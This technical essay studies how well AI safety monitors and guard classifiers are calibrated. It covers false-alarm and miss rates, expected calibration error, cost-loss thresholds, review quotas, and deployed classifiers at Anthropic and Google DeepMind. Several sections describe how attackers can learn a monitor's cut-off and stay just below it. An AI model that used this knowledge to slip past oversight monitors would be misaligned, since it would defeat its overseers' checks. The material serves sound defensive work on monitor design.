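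Some models mostly flagged too much and others too little. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. These tendencies hardly changed between random seeds, and they persisted when Hu dropped any one of the data sets.

The models' errors were less stable when the prompt changed. The models answered (A) to flag an item and (B) not to flag it. Hu tested four models on three data sets and found that swapping the letters changed which error was more common, misses or false alarms, in four of the 12 combinations. On a set of moral judgments, OLMo-2-7B went from missing 80% of the harmful items to missing 2%, while its false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%. An operator therefore can't assume that error rates measured with one prompt will hold for another.

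All six general models were overconfident. Their stated confidence averaged 94%, but their accuracy averaged 74%. The expected calibration error (ECE) over all items ranged from 0.126 for Qwen2.5-32B to 0.368 for Llama-3.1-8B. OLMo-2-7B had one of the lowest ECEs, at 0.127, even though it missed more than half of the harmful content.

Hu also reports separate ECEs for harmful and harmless items, which for Llama-3.1-8B were 0.030 and 0.730. These figures help show which way a model errs, but they don't measure calibration in the usual sense, because Hu sorts the cases by outcome before comparing confidence with accuracy. The perfectly calibrated monitor that gives every session a risk of 0.01 would have an ECE of 0.99 on harmful sessions, because it is 99% confident that each one is harmless.

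Fitting one temperature per model cut the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, far more than Liu and colleagues achieved. The test design probably explains much of the difference. Hu fitted the temperature on a random half of the items and tested it on the other half, so both halves had the same mix of data sets and the same share of harmful content. Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature on one data set and applied it to others. An operator whose traffic differs from the labeled sample is closer to Liu and colleagues' situation.

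Temperature scaling did not change any decision, because it never moves a probability across 0.5. It also kept the order of the models' confidence, which Hu evaluates separately by measuring how well low confidence identifies wrong decisions. (This order differs from the order of risk. For example, a case with a stated risk of 0.02 ranks near the bottom for risk but near the top for confidence.) If people reviewed the half of the items on which each model was least confident, the error rate on the other half would be 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B, compared with 17.3% on all items, and 24.7% for OLMo-2-7B, compared with 32.2%. OLMo-2-7B had the lower ECE, but its confidence was much less useful for finding its mistakes.

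The guards raised fewer false alarms than the general models and were better calibrated on average. Hu left moral judgments out of this comparison, since they are outside the guards' purpose. The guards' ECE ranged from 0.076 to 0.178, against a mean of 0.205 for the general models. Llama-3.1-8B raises that mean considerably, and the other five models average about 0.17. Qwen2.5-32B, at about 0.14, was better calibrated than two of the four guards. The two best guards, WildGuard and Aegis, were each trained on data that overlapped with one test set. ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four kinds of harm, missed 50% of the harmful items.

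### Calibrated overall but not in any one setting

A single expected calibration error (ECE) for a mixture of data sets can be misleading. OLMo-2-7B's ECE was 0.127 over all items but ranged from 0.039 to 0.446 on individual data sets.

Suppose a detector gives every case a risk of 0.3, and an operator uses it in two settings with the same number of cases. In the first setting, 10% of cases are harmful, and in the second, 50% are. The detector overstates the risk by 0.2 in the first setting and understates it by 0.2 in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.2 in each. Across both settings, 30% of cases are harmful, so the errors cancel and the pooled ECE is 0.

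Guo and colleagues found this pattern in Jev, the classifier that Cognetti and Krishnamachari put in front of a small language model. Jev's developer, TypeSafe AI, trained it to answer questions with calibrated probabilities instead of text. Guo and colleagues studied ten kinds of failure by AI models, including sycophancy, deception and following instructions planted by an attacker. They collected 7,193 outputs from a small open model across 44 benchmarks. Each benchmark's own scorer, either a fixed rule or another language model, labeled each output as a failure or not. On 31 of the benchmarks, they could ask Jev a standard yes-or-no question with a short description of the failure and record the probability it gave to "yes".

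Jev ranked the cases well. Its median AUROC was 0.886, and on 25 of the 31 benchmarks it beat simple classifiers trained on labeled cases from the same benchmark. Its probabilities were much less accurate. The median ECE was 0.168, compared with the 0.074 expected under perfect calibration, and on 24 benchmarks the ECE exceeded the 95th percentile expected under perfect calibration. Yet when all the benchmarks were pooled, the ECE was only 0.047.

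Most of Jev's calibration error within a benchmark came from an average probability that was too high or too low. This average differed from the actual share of failures by a median of 0.125. Expected calibration error (ECE) can never be smaller than this difference, and its median over the same files was 0.150. On tests of social bias, about 90% of the cases were failures, but Jev's average probability was 35%. On jailbreaks, where a model complies with a harmful request, the ECE was only 0.040. Over the whole collection, Jev's average probability was 34%, close to the actual failure rate of 36%.

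Murphy's decomposition gives a similar picture. The median resolution was 0.081 and the median reliability term 0.039, so on a typical benchmark Jev's probabilities were still more useful than the base rate alone, even before any correction. (Both figures are somewhat too high, because the samples are small.)

Calibration over a mixture of cases is useful to an operator whose traffic has the same mixture. But someone who buys a detector to find one kind of failure needs it to be calibrated for that kind, which a vendor's pooled figure doesn't show.

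### Repairs with no labels and with ten

Guo and colleagues tried to correct the overall level of Jev's scores from the scores alone, and its classifications got worse. They used a standard method that estimates the base rate from the distribution of unlabeled scores and adjusts every probability to match. Median F1 at a cut-off of 0.5 fell from 0.706 to between 0.571 and 0.690, depending on the starting estimate. The method assumes that only the mix of harmful and harmless cases changes between settings, while the distribution of scores within each group stays the same. Jev's scores, however, apparently mean different things for different kinds of failure.

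Using ten labeled cases from each benchmark to choose a new cut-off helped more, raising the median F1 to 0.793. With fifty labels, the median was only slightly higher, at 0.803 on the 26 benchmarks large enough for the test. The gain was largest where Jev ranked cases well but gave nearly all of them low probabilities. On one test of planted instructions, 46% of the cases were failures and the AUROC was 0.953, but a cut-off of 0.5 caught only about one failure in twenty. A fitted cut-off raised the F1 on that test from 0.095 to 0.928.

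On eight benchmarks the labels were better supported, either because they followed from a known correct answer or because researchers had checked the scorer against people. The new cut-off did not help on these benchmarks, and fitting it on ten labels lowered the F1 by a median of 0.025. Jev was still miscalibrated on six of the eight, so the original cut-off worked despite the wrong probabilities. Where the new cut-off did help, it improved one decision but did not correct the probabilities, so a stated risk of 0.2 was as wrong as before.

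The cut-off that gives the highest F1 is also a poor test of calibration. Even for a perfectly calibrated score, this cut-off is half of the highest F1 that the score can reach, or about 0.42 here. Jev's median cut-off of 0.35 is therefore not good evidence that its probabilities are too low.

*Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) gives a more extreme example of a misplaced cut-off. It tests monitors for AI agents that use tools and may read an attacker's instructions in an email or on a web page. One monitor added up several warning signals with fixed weights. On 200 replayed cases, 160 of which contained an attack, it had an AUROC of 0.999. Its accuracy was 98% at a cut-off of 0.453 but only 20% at 0.5, the same as if it had never raised an alarm. The weights had not been set so that a score of 0.5 meant a probability of 50%. A monitor that had learned its scores from the model's internal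 activations had the same AUROC and was 99.5% accurate at 0.5. Sinha warns that operators need to choose cut-offs on separate cases and re-estimate them at the base rate of actual use.

A detector's confidence can still be useful when its probabilities are wrong. When Guo and colleagues kept only the half of each benchmark's cases on which Jev's probability was furthest from 0.5, median accuracy rose from 79.3% to 93.3%. An operator could accept Jev's classifications on those cases and send the others to a person. This fails if the question given to the detector doesn't match what the label measures. On the tests of social bias, the label depended on a difference between two outputs that the standard question did not describe, and Jev misclassified all of the 10% of cases on which it was most confident.

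### From benchmarks to live traffic

Harm is far more common in these tests than in most live traffic. Half of Hu's items are harmful, as are 80% of the cases that Sinha replayed. Across the 31 benchmarks for Jev, the harmful share ranges from 9% to 94%. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on a test where half the cases are harmful, and an operator then uses it where 1% are. Even if harmful and harmless cases each look the same as they did in the test, the odds of harm at every score fall by a factor of 99. A stated risk of 0.90 then corresponds to an actual risk of about 8%, and a stated risk of 0.50 to 1%. Temperature scaling on the original test cannot prevent this, because it leaves a score of 0.50 unchanged.

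A different base rate can also change which model is the better choice. Hu calculates that if a miss and a false alarm count as equally bad, OLMo-2-7B is the best of the general models when 1% of content is harmful, because it raises the fewest false alarms. But it would still decide about 10% of cases wrongly, whereas flagging nothing would be wrong in only 1%.

The tests leave out some of the hardest cases as well. In one of Hu's sources, people rated statements for toxicity from 1 to 5, and Hu dropped those rated 3. That gives clean labels, but a live monitor has to score borderline cases too. Guo and colleagues tested Jev on responses that had each been judged by three people. Jev agreed with the majority 96% of the time when the three were unanimous and 71% when they were split.

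Calibration also depends on who decides what counts as harmful. Language models supplied many of the labels for the Jev study. For one benchmark, two models given the same instructions agreed barely more often than chance on the cases that a model should have declined to answer. Jev's median AUROC was 0.949 on benchmarks with unchecked labels and 0.872 on those with firmer labels. This difference could be due to chance, or to models sharing the same mistakes. Hu had two AI judges relabel 150 items, and overall the judges agreed well with the original labels. But on the 25 items from one data set, they agreed much more closely with each other than with the original labels.

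Sometimes the label describes a different event from the one the operator cares about. The labels on Sinha's replayed cases record whether an attack was present, not whether the agent obeyed it. In a later experiment in the same study, the agent took no unsafe action in 99 of 240 attacked cases, so a perfectly calibrated probability of attack would overstate the risk of an unsafe action there.

Labeling errors distort measured calibration much more when harm is rare. If a judge mislabels 2% of harmful cases and 2% of harmless ones, the errors cancel on a balanced test, and the judge still labels half the cases harmful. In traffic where 1% of cases are harmful, it would label almost 3% harmful, and most of those labels would be wrong. A perfectly calibrated monitor would then seem to understate the risk threefold, and an operator who adjusted it to match the judge would make it overstate the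 risk.

People could label a random sample of live traffic instead, but they would need a large one. At a base rate of 1%, a sample of 1,400 sessions, about as many cases as Hu used, would contain around 14 harmful ones. The three-group monitor would put only about 14 of the 1,400 sessions in group C, far too few to tell a true risk of 55% from one of 40% or 70%.

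## Thresholds set at a stated level of risk

A rule that blocks anything with a stated risk above 30% treats the score as a probability, and some oversight systems work this way. *ProbGuard* (2025) describes a monitor for AI agents that intervenes when the predicted chance of staying safe falls below a chosen number, such as 70%. The guard model in *OpenGuardrails* (2025) compares the probability it assigns to "unsafe" with a threshold that the operator can adjust. A probability scale makes such a threshold easy to read, but someone still has to choose the number. Meteorologists derive theirs from the cost of acting and the losses that acting would prevent.

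### The cost-loss rule

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces the usual model to a 1922 paper by Anders Ångström on weather warnings. In that model, acting costs C whether or not the case is harmful, and fully prevents any harm. Doing nothing costs nothing if the case is harmless and causes a loss L if it is harmful.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
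|---|---|---|
| Act | C | C |
| Do nothing | L | 0 |

Take all the cases in which the probability of harm is q. Acting costs C per case, and doing nothing costs q × L per case on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when q × L is greater than C, which means when

q > C ÷ L

The right-hand side is the cost-loss ratio. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) gives the example of protection that costs a tenth of the loss, in which case the user should act whenever the probability is above 0.1. A chosen threshold also implies a ratio. An operator who blocks at 30% is acting as if a harmful session were 3.3 times as bad as a block.

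In this derivation, q is the actual frequency of harm among the cases. The operator doesn't know q, so they compare the stated probability p with C ÷ L instead. This relies on calibration, as does Palmer and Richardson's rule, which treats the forecast probability as accurate. If p equals q for every score, the operator picks the lower-cost action for each group of cases, which can't cost more than picking one action for all of them. The risk stated for each individual session need not be exactly right. Van Calster, Nieboer and Steyerberg (2015), in *A Calibration Hierarchy for Risk Models*, call agreement at each score "moderate" calibration and conclude that it guarantees decisions that do no harm.

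### One monitor, four losses

Suppose the operator of the three-group monitor can have a session checked at a cost of 1, and a harmful session left unchecked causes a loss of 10. The cut-off is then a 0.10 probability of harm.

- Taking the stated risks at face value, the operator checks groups B and C. The 1,000 checks cost 1,000, and the nine harmful sessions in group A cost 90, for a total of 1,090.
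- An operator who ignores the monitor and knows only the base rate of 1% checks nothing, since checking everything would cost 10,000. The 100 harmful sessions cost 1,000.
- With calibrated risks, only group C is above the cut-off. The 100 checks cost 100, and the 45 harmful sessions in A and B cost 450, for a total of 550.

The monitor as issued is worse than no monitor, even though its AUROC is 0.932. Recalibration cuts the total by about half.

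If the loss is only 2, the cut-off is 0.50. Group C is above it at both its stated risk of 0.95 and its true risk of 0.55, while A and B are below it either way. The stated risks are as wrong as before, but they no longer change any decision, so the operator loses 100 to checks and 90 to missed harm with or without recalibration.

| Loss | Cut-off | Stated risks | No monitor | Calibrated risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
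| 2 | 0.50 | 190 | 200 | 190 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1,090 | 1,000 | 550 |
| 30 | 0.033 | 10,000 | 3,000 | 1,270 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,900 |

With a loss of 30, the cut-off falls below the 0.05 that the monitor assigns to group A. The operator then checks all 10,000 sessions and pays nearly eight times as much as it would with calibrated risks.

An error in the level changes a decision only if the cut-off lies between the stated risk and the true one. That range is 0.001 to 0.05 for group A, 0.04 to 0.40 for group B, and 0.55 to 0.95 for group C. A cut-off of 0.50 falls between the ranges for B and C, so the errors change no decisions there. Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, gives misses and false alarms equal weight, which Flores and colleagues show corresponds to a cost-loss ratio of one half. They found that accuracy was the most common measure for such classifiers at two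 of the three machine-learning conferences they surveyed. At a cut-off of 0.50, the three-group monitor is 99.1% accurate before and after recalibration, so testing its accuracy there would not reveal the problem.

The size of an error is therefore a poor guide to the loss it causes. At a cut-off of 0.10, the monitor could overstate group C's risk by 0.40 without adding to the operator's loss. If it had given group B a risk of 0.11, only 0.07 too high, it would still have added the full 540. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) proves that the extra loss per case from taking scores at face value can never exceed the expected calibration error times the loss. For the three-group monitor with a loss of 10, that limit is 8,050 over all the sessions, about 15 times the 540 actually added. A low calibration error thus limits the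 harm from taking scores at face value, but a high one does not show that the decisions are bad.

Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021) make the same point about medicine in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*. They prove that if a score is already calibrated at a given cut-off, no order-preserving correction can make it more useful there. One US guideline recommends statins, which lower cholesterol, to people whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is above 7.5%. Among 538 Black men in a long-running study, the guideline's calculator gave an average risk of 12.5%, but only 7.1% developed the disease. Using its scores unadjusted would have meant giving statins to about 65% of the men who did not develop the disease. A recalibration that gave most weight to risks near the cut-off lowered this to 43%, but it also lowered the share treated among men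 who did develop the disease, from 87% to 76%. The sample was small, and the estimates of overall benefit are very uncertain.

### Relative value

Costs in money are hard to compare between users, so meteorologists rescale them:

relative value = (cost using the base rate − cost using the forecast) ÷ (cost using the base rate − cost with perfect foresight)

A perfect forecast has a relative value of 1, and a forecast that saves nothing has a value of 0. If the value is negative, the user would do better to ignore the forecast. In the example, an operator with perfect foresight would check only the harmful sessions, at a total cost of 100. With a loss of 10, the relative value is −0.10 for the stated risks and 0.50 for the calibrated ones.

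Murphy showed in 1977 that calibrated probability forecasts are worth at least as much as the base rate at every cost-loss ratio, and more whenever they change the user's decision. Unreliable forecasts can be worth less than the base rate at some ratios. He also found, in both invented and real forecasts, that moderately unreliable probabilities usually still beat the base rate. The three-group monitor's stated risks are much less reliable than that, yet they beat the base rate when the loss is between about 11 and 20. Just below and just above that range, they are worse than the base rate.

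Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, measured the relative value of five-day forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) for the Northern Hemisphere outside the tropics in the winter of 2001–02. A single yes-or-no forecast of more than 1 mm of rain in a day gave users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast. Users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 gained nothing. The centre also ran its model many times from slightly different starting conditions and used the share of runs with rain as a probability. When each user acted at the cut-off that suited them best, everyone gained more than from the single forecast, and many more users gained something.

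The value of such a forecast is highest for users whose cost-loss ratio equals the base rate, because the base rate alone gives them no reason to prefer acting over waiting. For a single yes-or-no rule, the relative value at that point equals the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. The three-group monitor reaches that point when the loss is 100. After calibration, the operator checks groups B and C, and the relative value is 0.91 − 0.092, or about 0.82.

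### Heavy rain and a misleading gap

Richardson also looked at heavier rain, more than 20 mm in a day, which fell on only 2% of occasions. The Brier skill score was 0.06, close to no skill. The ROC skill score (2 × AUROC − 1) was 0.65. Because the AUROC ignores calibration, a reader might conclude from the gap between these scores that the probabilities were badly wrong.

If many users face the same potential loss and their cost-loss ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the Brier skill score is their total savings from following the forecast, as a share of what they would save with perfect foresight. Even a good forecast seldom gives a rare event a high probability, so users with high ratios hardly ever act and save almost nothing. In Richardson's data, the value peaked at about 0.6 and was concentrated among users with low ratios, which an average over evenly spread users doesn't show.

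The three-group monitor shows that the gap between the ROC and Brier skill scores can appear without any miscalibration. When only one session in a thousand is harmful, the freshly recalibrated monitor has the same Brier skill score of 0.06 but a ROC skill score of 0.86. A Brier skill score clearly below zero in a large sample would be evidence of miscalibration, because a calibrated forecast can do worse than a constant forecast of the base rate only by chance.

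Neither score matches the needs of most real users. The studies that Richardson cites put the cost-loss ratio at 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards and 0.125 for gritting winter roads, all at the low end of the scale. In *A skill score based on economic value for probability forecasts*, Wilks (2001) found that any single summary of value can depend very strongly on which ratios one assumes. Flores and colleagues propose averaging the extra cost only over the ratios that are plausible for the decision. An operator who believes that a missed attack costs 5 to 20 times as much as a check would then judge monitors only on cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.20.

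### When a clinical model does harm

Medical researchers have studied the same failure as "clinical harm", where using a risk model leads to worse results than treating everyone or no one. Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of Risk Prediction Models*, distorted the probabilities of simulated models without changing how they ranked patients. Every distortion reduced the benefit of using the model. Models that overstated risk became harmful at some cut-offs above the base rate, and models that understated it became harmful at some cut-offs below it.

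If a score overstates every risk, any case that scores below the cut-off also has a true risk below it, so the user is right to leave it alone. Following the score is then never worse than acting on every case. It can be worse than doing nothing, but that matters only when doing nothing is the better default, which is when the cut-off is above the base rate. If a score understates every risk, following it is never worse than doing nothing but can be worse than acting on every case, which matters only when the cut-off is below the base rate. Overstated risks are therefore the greater danger for an operator guarding against moderate losses. When losses are very large, the cut-off drops below the base rate and understated risks become the greater danger.

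Van Calster and Vickers give a real example involving men who have had chemotherapy for testicular cancer. Surgeons often remove the remaining lymph nodes, which is pointless if the tissue is benign. A model to predict which patients had benign tissue was built on 150 Norwegian patients, 52% of whom had it. Among 315 patients in Indiana, only 27% had benign tissue. The model's AUROC fell from 0.85 in Norway to 0.77 in Indiana, and its predicted probabilities were too extreme. Using the model was harmful at cut-offs up to 0.15 and between 0.65 and 0.90. Recalibration removed the harm at all of these cut-offs.

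### Agents that decide when to ask

An AI agent faces the same choice when it can either carry out its own decision or pass it to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, apply the cost-loss rule to this case: the agent should escalate when its chance of being wrong exceeds the cost of a person's time divided by the cost of an error. They prove that this cut-off is the best one if the agent's estimate of its own accuracy is calibrated. A constant bias in the estimate has the same effect as moving the cut-off, and the expected cost grows with the bias. (It grows only if some cases lie between the right cut-off and the shifted one.)

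Researchers tested eight models from the Qwen, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral families on tasks such as approving loans and moderating comments. To infer how accurate each model believed itself to be, they compared how often it escalated cases when it was told what accuracy to expect and when it wasn't. By this indirect measure, the models were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated on average, since its inferred estimate of its own accuracy was 80% and its actual accuracy was 78%. In individual conditions, however, the estimate ranged from 38 percentage points too low to 27 too high.

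Training a small Qwen model to work out the expected costs step by step made its decisions almost perfect, as long as the prompt contained an accuracy figure. Without that figure, the model generated its own, usually between 75% and 85%. It still did the arithmetic correctly but used the wrong probability, so when an error cost four times as much as an escalation, only 48% to 68% of its decisions were correct.

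### Costs that nobody knows

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge that their model assumes known, fixed costs. In oversight, the cost of a check might include a reviewer's time and a delay for the customer, and the loss might range from a rude reply to a deleted database. Because losses differ between cases, a single cut-off is a compromise. An operator who can estimate the loss for each case can multiply that loss by its probability and compare the result with the cost of a check.

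A rough estimate of the loss is often enough. With calibrated risks, the operator of the three-group monitor should check only group C whenever the loss is between about 1.8 and 25 times the cost of a check. *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems* (2026) reports similar tolerance for a program that decides when a data stream warrants a call to a language model. Random variation of about 30% in the cost of a call raised total costs by less than 5%, and much larger variation raised them by 15% to 20%. Random variation partly averages out, though, unlike a thousandfold underestimate of the loss.

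If the loss from a harmful session could be a million times the cost of a check, the cut-off is one in a million. Even group A's true risk of 0.1% is far above that, so the operator should check everything and the monitor makes no difference. To be useful, a monitor would have to identify sessions with a risk below one in a million, and showing that a group is that safe would take about three million sessions with no harmful ones. *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts* (Zhu, Toth and colleagues, 2001) describes a mild form of this problem. Its forecasts came from 14 model runs, too few to distinguish very small probabilities, and had slightly negative value for users with very low cost-loss ratios.

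The rule also minimizes the average cost over many cases, so it can be a poor guide for someone whom a single loss could ruin. A University of Utah course page, *Meteorology 5540*, warns forecasters about such clients. Richardson deals with this problem by asking about preferences instead of prices. The user states the lowest probability of the worst outcome at which they would pay for protection, and this becomes the cut-off. The method can also help where the loss is a human life and no price seems right.

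An operator who wants more safety than a cut-off of 0.10 provides can use calibrated risks and lower the cut-off to 0.03. The operator would then check groups B and C, the same sessions that the uncorrected monitor flags at 0.10. Lowering the cut-off makes the extra caution an open choice that other people can question. An overstated risk also adds caution, but only through an accident of the monitor's scale, and the next update could remove it.

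### Interventions that only partly work

The basic model assumes that acting prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only part, the operator should set the cut-off at the cost of acting divided by the preventable part of the loss. The weaker the intervention, the more the operator loses by acting on exaggerated scores. Suppose a check costs 1 and prevents half of a loss of 10. The cut-off rises from 0.10 to 0.20, and both versions of the three-group monitor still flag the same groups. Acting on calibrated risks now gives a total of 825, still below the 1,000 for doing nothing, while acting on the stated risks gives 1,545.

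A reviewer can also make mistakes of their own. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a cut-off for a junior AI agent that can pass its task to a more capable but fallible senior one. Ignoring the cost of any work the junior has left to do, it should escalate when

chance that the junior is wrong > chance that the senior is wrong + C ÷ L

If the senior is wrong 10% of the time, the cut-off cannot fall below 10%, however large the loss. With a cost of 1 and a loss of 100, the cut-off is 11% instead of 1%. This formula assumes that the senior replaces the junior's answer and is equally likely to fail on every task. The minimum does not apply to a reviewer who can only stop a harmful action and never causes one. In either case, the operator needs calibrated estimates of both the risk and how well the intervention works.

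### People who learn the threshold

Attackers can change their behavior once they know what a monitor blocks. Suppose the three-group monitor is calibrated and the operator checks only group C. The people behind the 55 harmful sessions there find out and adjust their sessions to look like those in group B. The 45 sessions left in C are harmless, so the operator's loss is 45 from useless checks plus 1,000 from missed harm. Recalibration can't fix this, because group B now contains 91 harmful sessions out of 955, a risk of 9.5%, which is just under the 10% cut-off. The best response to the corrected scores is to check nothing, so the monitor is worthless at this loss.

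*Configuration of Detection Software* (Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2004) compares two ways for a firm to set its fraud detector. One treats the amount of fraud as given, as the cost-loss rule does. The other uses game theory to model how fraudsters respond to the detector. In most circumstances the game-theoretic setting cost the firm less, because the simpler method often made the detector too strict or too lenient. But the game-theoretic method requires knowing what fraudsters stand to gain and lose, which is hard to estimate, and when the two methods gave similar settings, the simpler one could do as well or better.

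Another weakness of a fixed cut-off is that attackers can stay just below it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2017) models a defender who wants to catch attacks without too many false alarms and an attacker who weighs the reward of an attack against the penalty for being detected. In this model, the defender has to choose at random among several thresholds, which are set on how much the attacker would gain from an attack rather than on how probable an attack is. The attacker mostly imitates the kinds of normal behavior that gain the most. The sessions most worth checking may therefore include some that look ordinary and have a low stated risk, because an attacker would gain the most from them.

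## False-alarm quotas and review queues

An operator who cannot quantify the harm of a missed attack can instead set the cut-off by deciding how many harmless cases they are willing to disturb, or how many cases their staff have time to read. Neither approach uses the stated probabilities, so a monitor that misstates every risk can still work well for both. The results do depend on how well the monitor ranks the highest-scoring cases, and AUROC is a poor guide to that.

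### Rules that use only the order

A false-alarm quota limits the share of harmless cases that a monitor may flag. To apply a quota of 0.5%, the operator collects sessions known to be harmless, sorts them by score and picks the lowest cut-off that no more than 0.5% of them exceed. For the three-group monitor, the cut-off falls between the scores of B and C, because flagging C alone gives a false-alarm rate of 0.45% and adding B raises it to 9.2%. The operator therefore flags only group C and catches 55 of the 100 harmful sessions.

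If the monitor reported 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92 instead, the cut-off would lie between 0.91 and 0.92, and the operator would flag the same 100 sessions. Any strictly increasing change to the scores keeps the sessions in the same order, so the operator can adjust the cut-off to flag the same ones.

In a review queue, reviewers read the k cases with the highest scores, where k is the number they have time for. As long as the monitor scores group C highest, reviewers with time for 100 cases read that group and find 55 harmful sessions, whatever the exact scores are. If the monitor gives every session a risk of 0.01, they can only pick 100 at random and will find one harmful session on average.

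A quota is unaffected by the scores' values only if someone resets the cut-off when the scores change. If the operator kept a cut-off of 0.90 after the provider corrected group C's score to 0.55, the monitor would no longer flag anything. A queue avoids this problem because it has no stored cut-off.

Quotas and queues also respond differently to a surge in harmful sessions. If harmful sessions tripled, with the same share falling in each group, group C would contain 165 harmful sessions and 45 harmless ones. The quota would flag all 210 and still catch 55% of the harmful sessions, but there would be twice as many flags to handle. A queue of 100 would find only about 79 of the 300 harmful sessions, or 26%. On a quiet day, the queue would still have reviewers read 100 sessions, even if none were harmful.

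### Cut-offs in deployed classifiers

Anthropic has used quotas for the classifiers that block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe three such systems. They set each system's main cut-off so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats with ChatGPT. They call this figure a refusal rate in some places and a false-positive rate in others. The two rates are nearly the same if hardly anyone in WildChat was asking how to build weapons.

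When harm is more common, it matters whether the quota applies to all sessions or only to harmless ones. If the operator of the three-group monitor applied the 0.5% quota to all sessions, they could flag only 50, which is half of group C, and would catch about half as many harmful sessions.

On Anthropic's own traffic, the three systems refused 0.073%, 0.038% and 0.036% of queries. All three rates were within the quota, but the highest was about twice the lowest, so a quota set on one collection of chats only roughly predicts the refusal rate on other traffic. The system with the lowest rate had two stages, and Cunningham and colleagues set the cut-off for the first stage, which uses less compute, to limit misses instead of false alarms. They made it low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in Anthropic's internal test sets, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage.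 Like a false-alarm quota, this method uses only the order of the scores. They report that their final system flagged 0.05% of live traffic over a month, but not how they chose its cut-off.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, and the findings informed the ones Google uses in Gemini. The researchers chose the cut-off that minimised a weighted sum of error rates on validation data, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic and 5 for missed attacks. Relabelling the scores would not affect this choice either, because the error rates available to a monitor depend only on how it ranks the cases.

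These weights make the false-alarm rate count ten times as much as the missed-attack rate, but the relative weight of a single false alarm or missed attack depends on how common attacks are. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, there are 999 harmless requests for each attack, so one missed attack counts as much as about 100 false alarms. If one request in 100,000 is an attack, one missed attack counts as much as about 10,000 false alarms.

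Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because too many attacks got through. For the probe they selected for further study, the change raised false alarms on ordinary short prompts from 0.2% to 0.7% and lowered missed short attacks from 17% to 9%. In effect, they judged the weights by the resulting error rates rather than by estimating how much harm each kind of error would do.

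They also tried a measure with hard limits on false alarms but found its jumps confusing. The three-group monitor has such a jump. It flags nothing with a quota of 0.45%, but with a quota of 0.46% it flags group C and catches 55 harmful sessions.

A single cut-off can produce very different false-alarm rates for different users. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, but 6.7% of harmless security questions and 11.5% of longer harmless security conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an earlier Anthropic system raised false alarms on 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one test set and 26% in a harder one. When Cunningham and colleagues gave a probe and separate classifiers the same 0.1% quota on WildChat, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did. A quota over all traffic limits the average false-alarm rate, but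 the rate for chemists and security researchers can be far higher.

The size of the false-alarm quota is a policy choice. According to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, the company tuned Claude Fable 5's safeguards for robustness first, so harmless technical work sometimes triggers them, and the user then gets an answer from a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that reduced switches to the less capable model on biology questions by about 85% in testing. For Fable 5.1, which is better at hacking, Anthropic chose a "wider safety margin" in cybersecurity. A fall in false alarms is hard to judge without the matching detection rate, because it could come from a better classifier or from a looser cut-off that lets more harmful requests through.

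### Why a high AUROC can go with few detections

Suppose the three-group monitor gave its highest score to 100 harmless sessions from group A, perhaps automated backups that look like mass deletion. Its AUROC would fall only from 0.932 to 0.923, because these sessions are about 1% of the harmless ones and therefore appear in about 1% of the pairs. But a team that can review 100 sessions would see only backups and find no harmful sessions, instead of 55. Under a 1% false-alarm quota, the monitor would flag nothing, because the backups alone are slightly more than 1% of harmless sessions.

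A short calculation shows how little the AUROC guarantees. If a monitor catches a share d of harmful cases when it flags a share q of harmless ones, its AUROC can be as high as

1 − q × (1 − d)

A monitor can therefore have an AUROC of 0.95 but catch nothing at a 5% false-alarm rate, or an AUROC of 0.999 but catch nothing at a 0.1% rate. An AUROC of 0.957 guarantees a detection rate of only 14% at a 5% false-alarm rate.

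Real monitors usually do better than this minimum, but the gap between AUROC and detection can still be large. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors for language models under quotas of 5% and 10%. In one task, the monitor had to recognize prompts about high-stakes situations. In another, it had to predict whether a small Llama model would refuse a request before the model had written anything. Gao compared monitors that used only text with monitors that also used the model's activations, and set every cut-off on separate harmless cases. ("Harmless" here means a case without the property that the monitor looks for.)

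| Task and monitor | AUROC | 5% quota: false alarms | 5% quota: detected | 10% quota: false alarms | 10% quota: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes, text only | 0.940 | 0.3% | 38% | 5.0% | 67% |
| High stakes, with activations | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64% | 2.3% | 74% |
| Refusal, text only | 0.899 | 4.7% | 61% | 11.8% | 74% |
| Refusal, with activations | 0.935 | 2.4% | 72% | 9.1% | 78% |

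On the high-stakes task, adding activations raised the AUROC by less than 0.02 but raised detection under the 5% quota from 38% to 64%. Someone who compared only the AUROCs would have missed most of the benefit.

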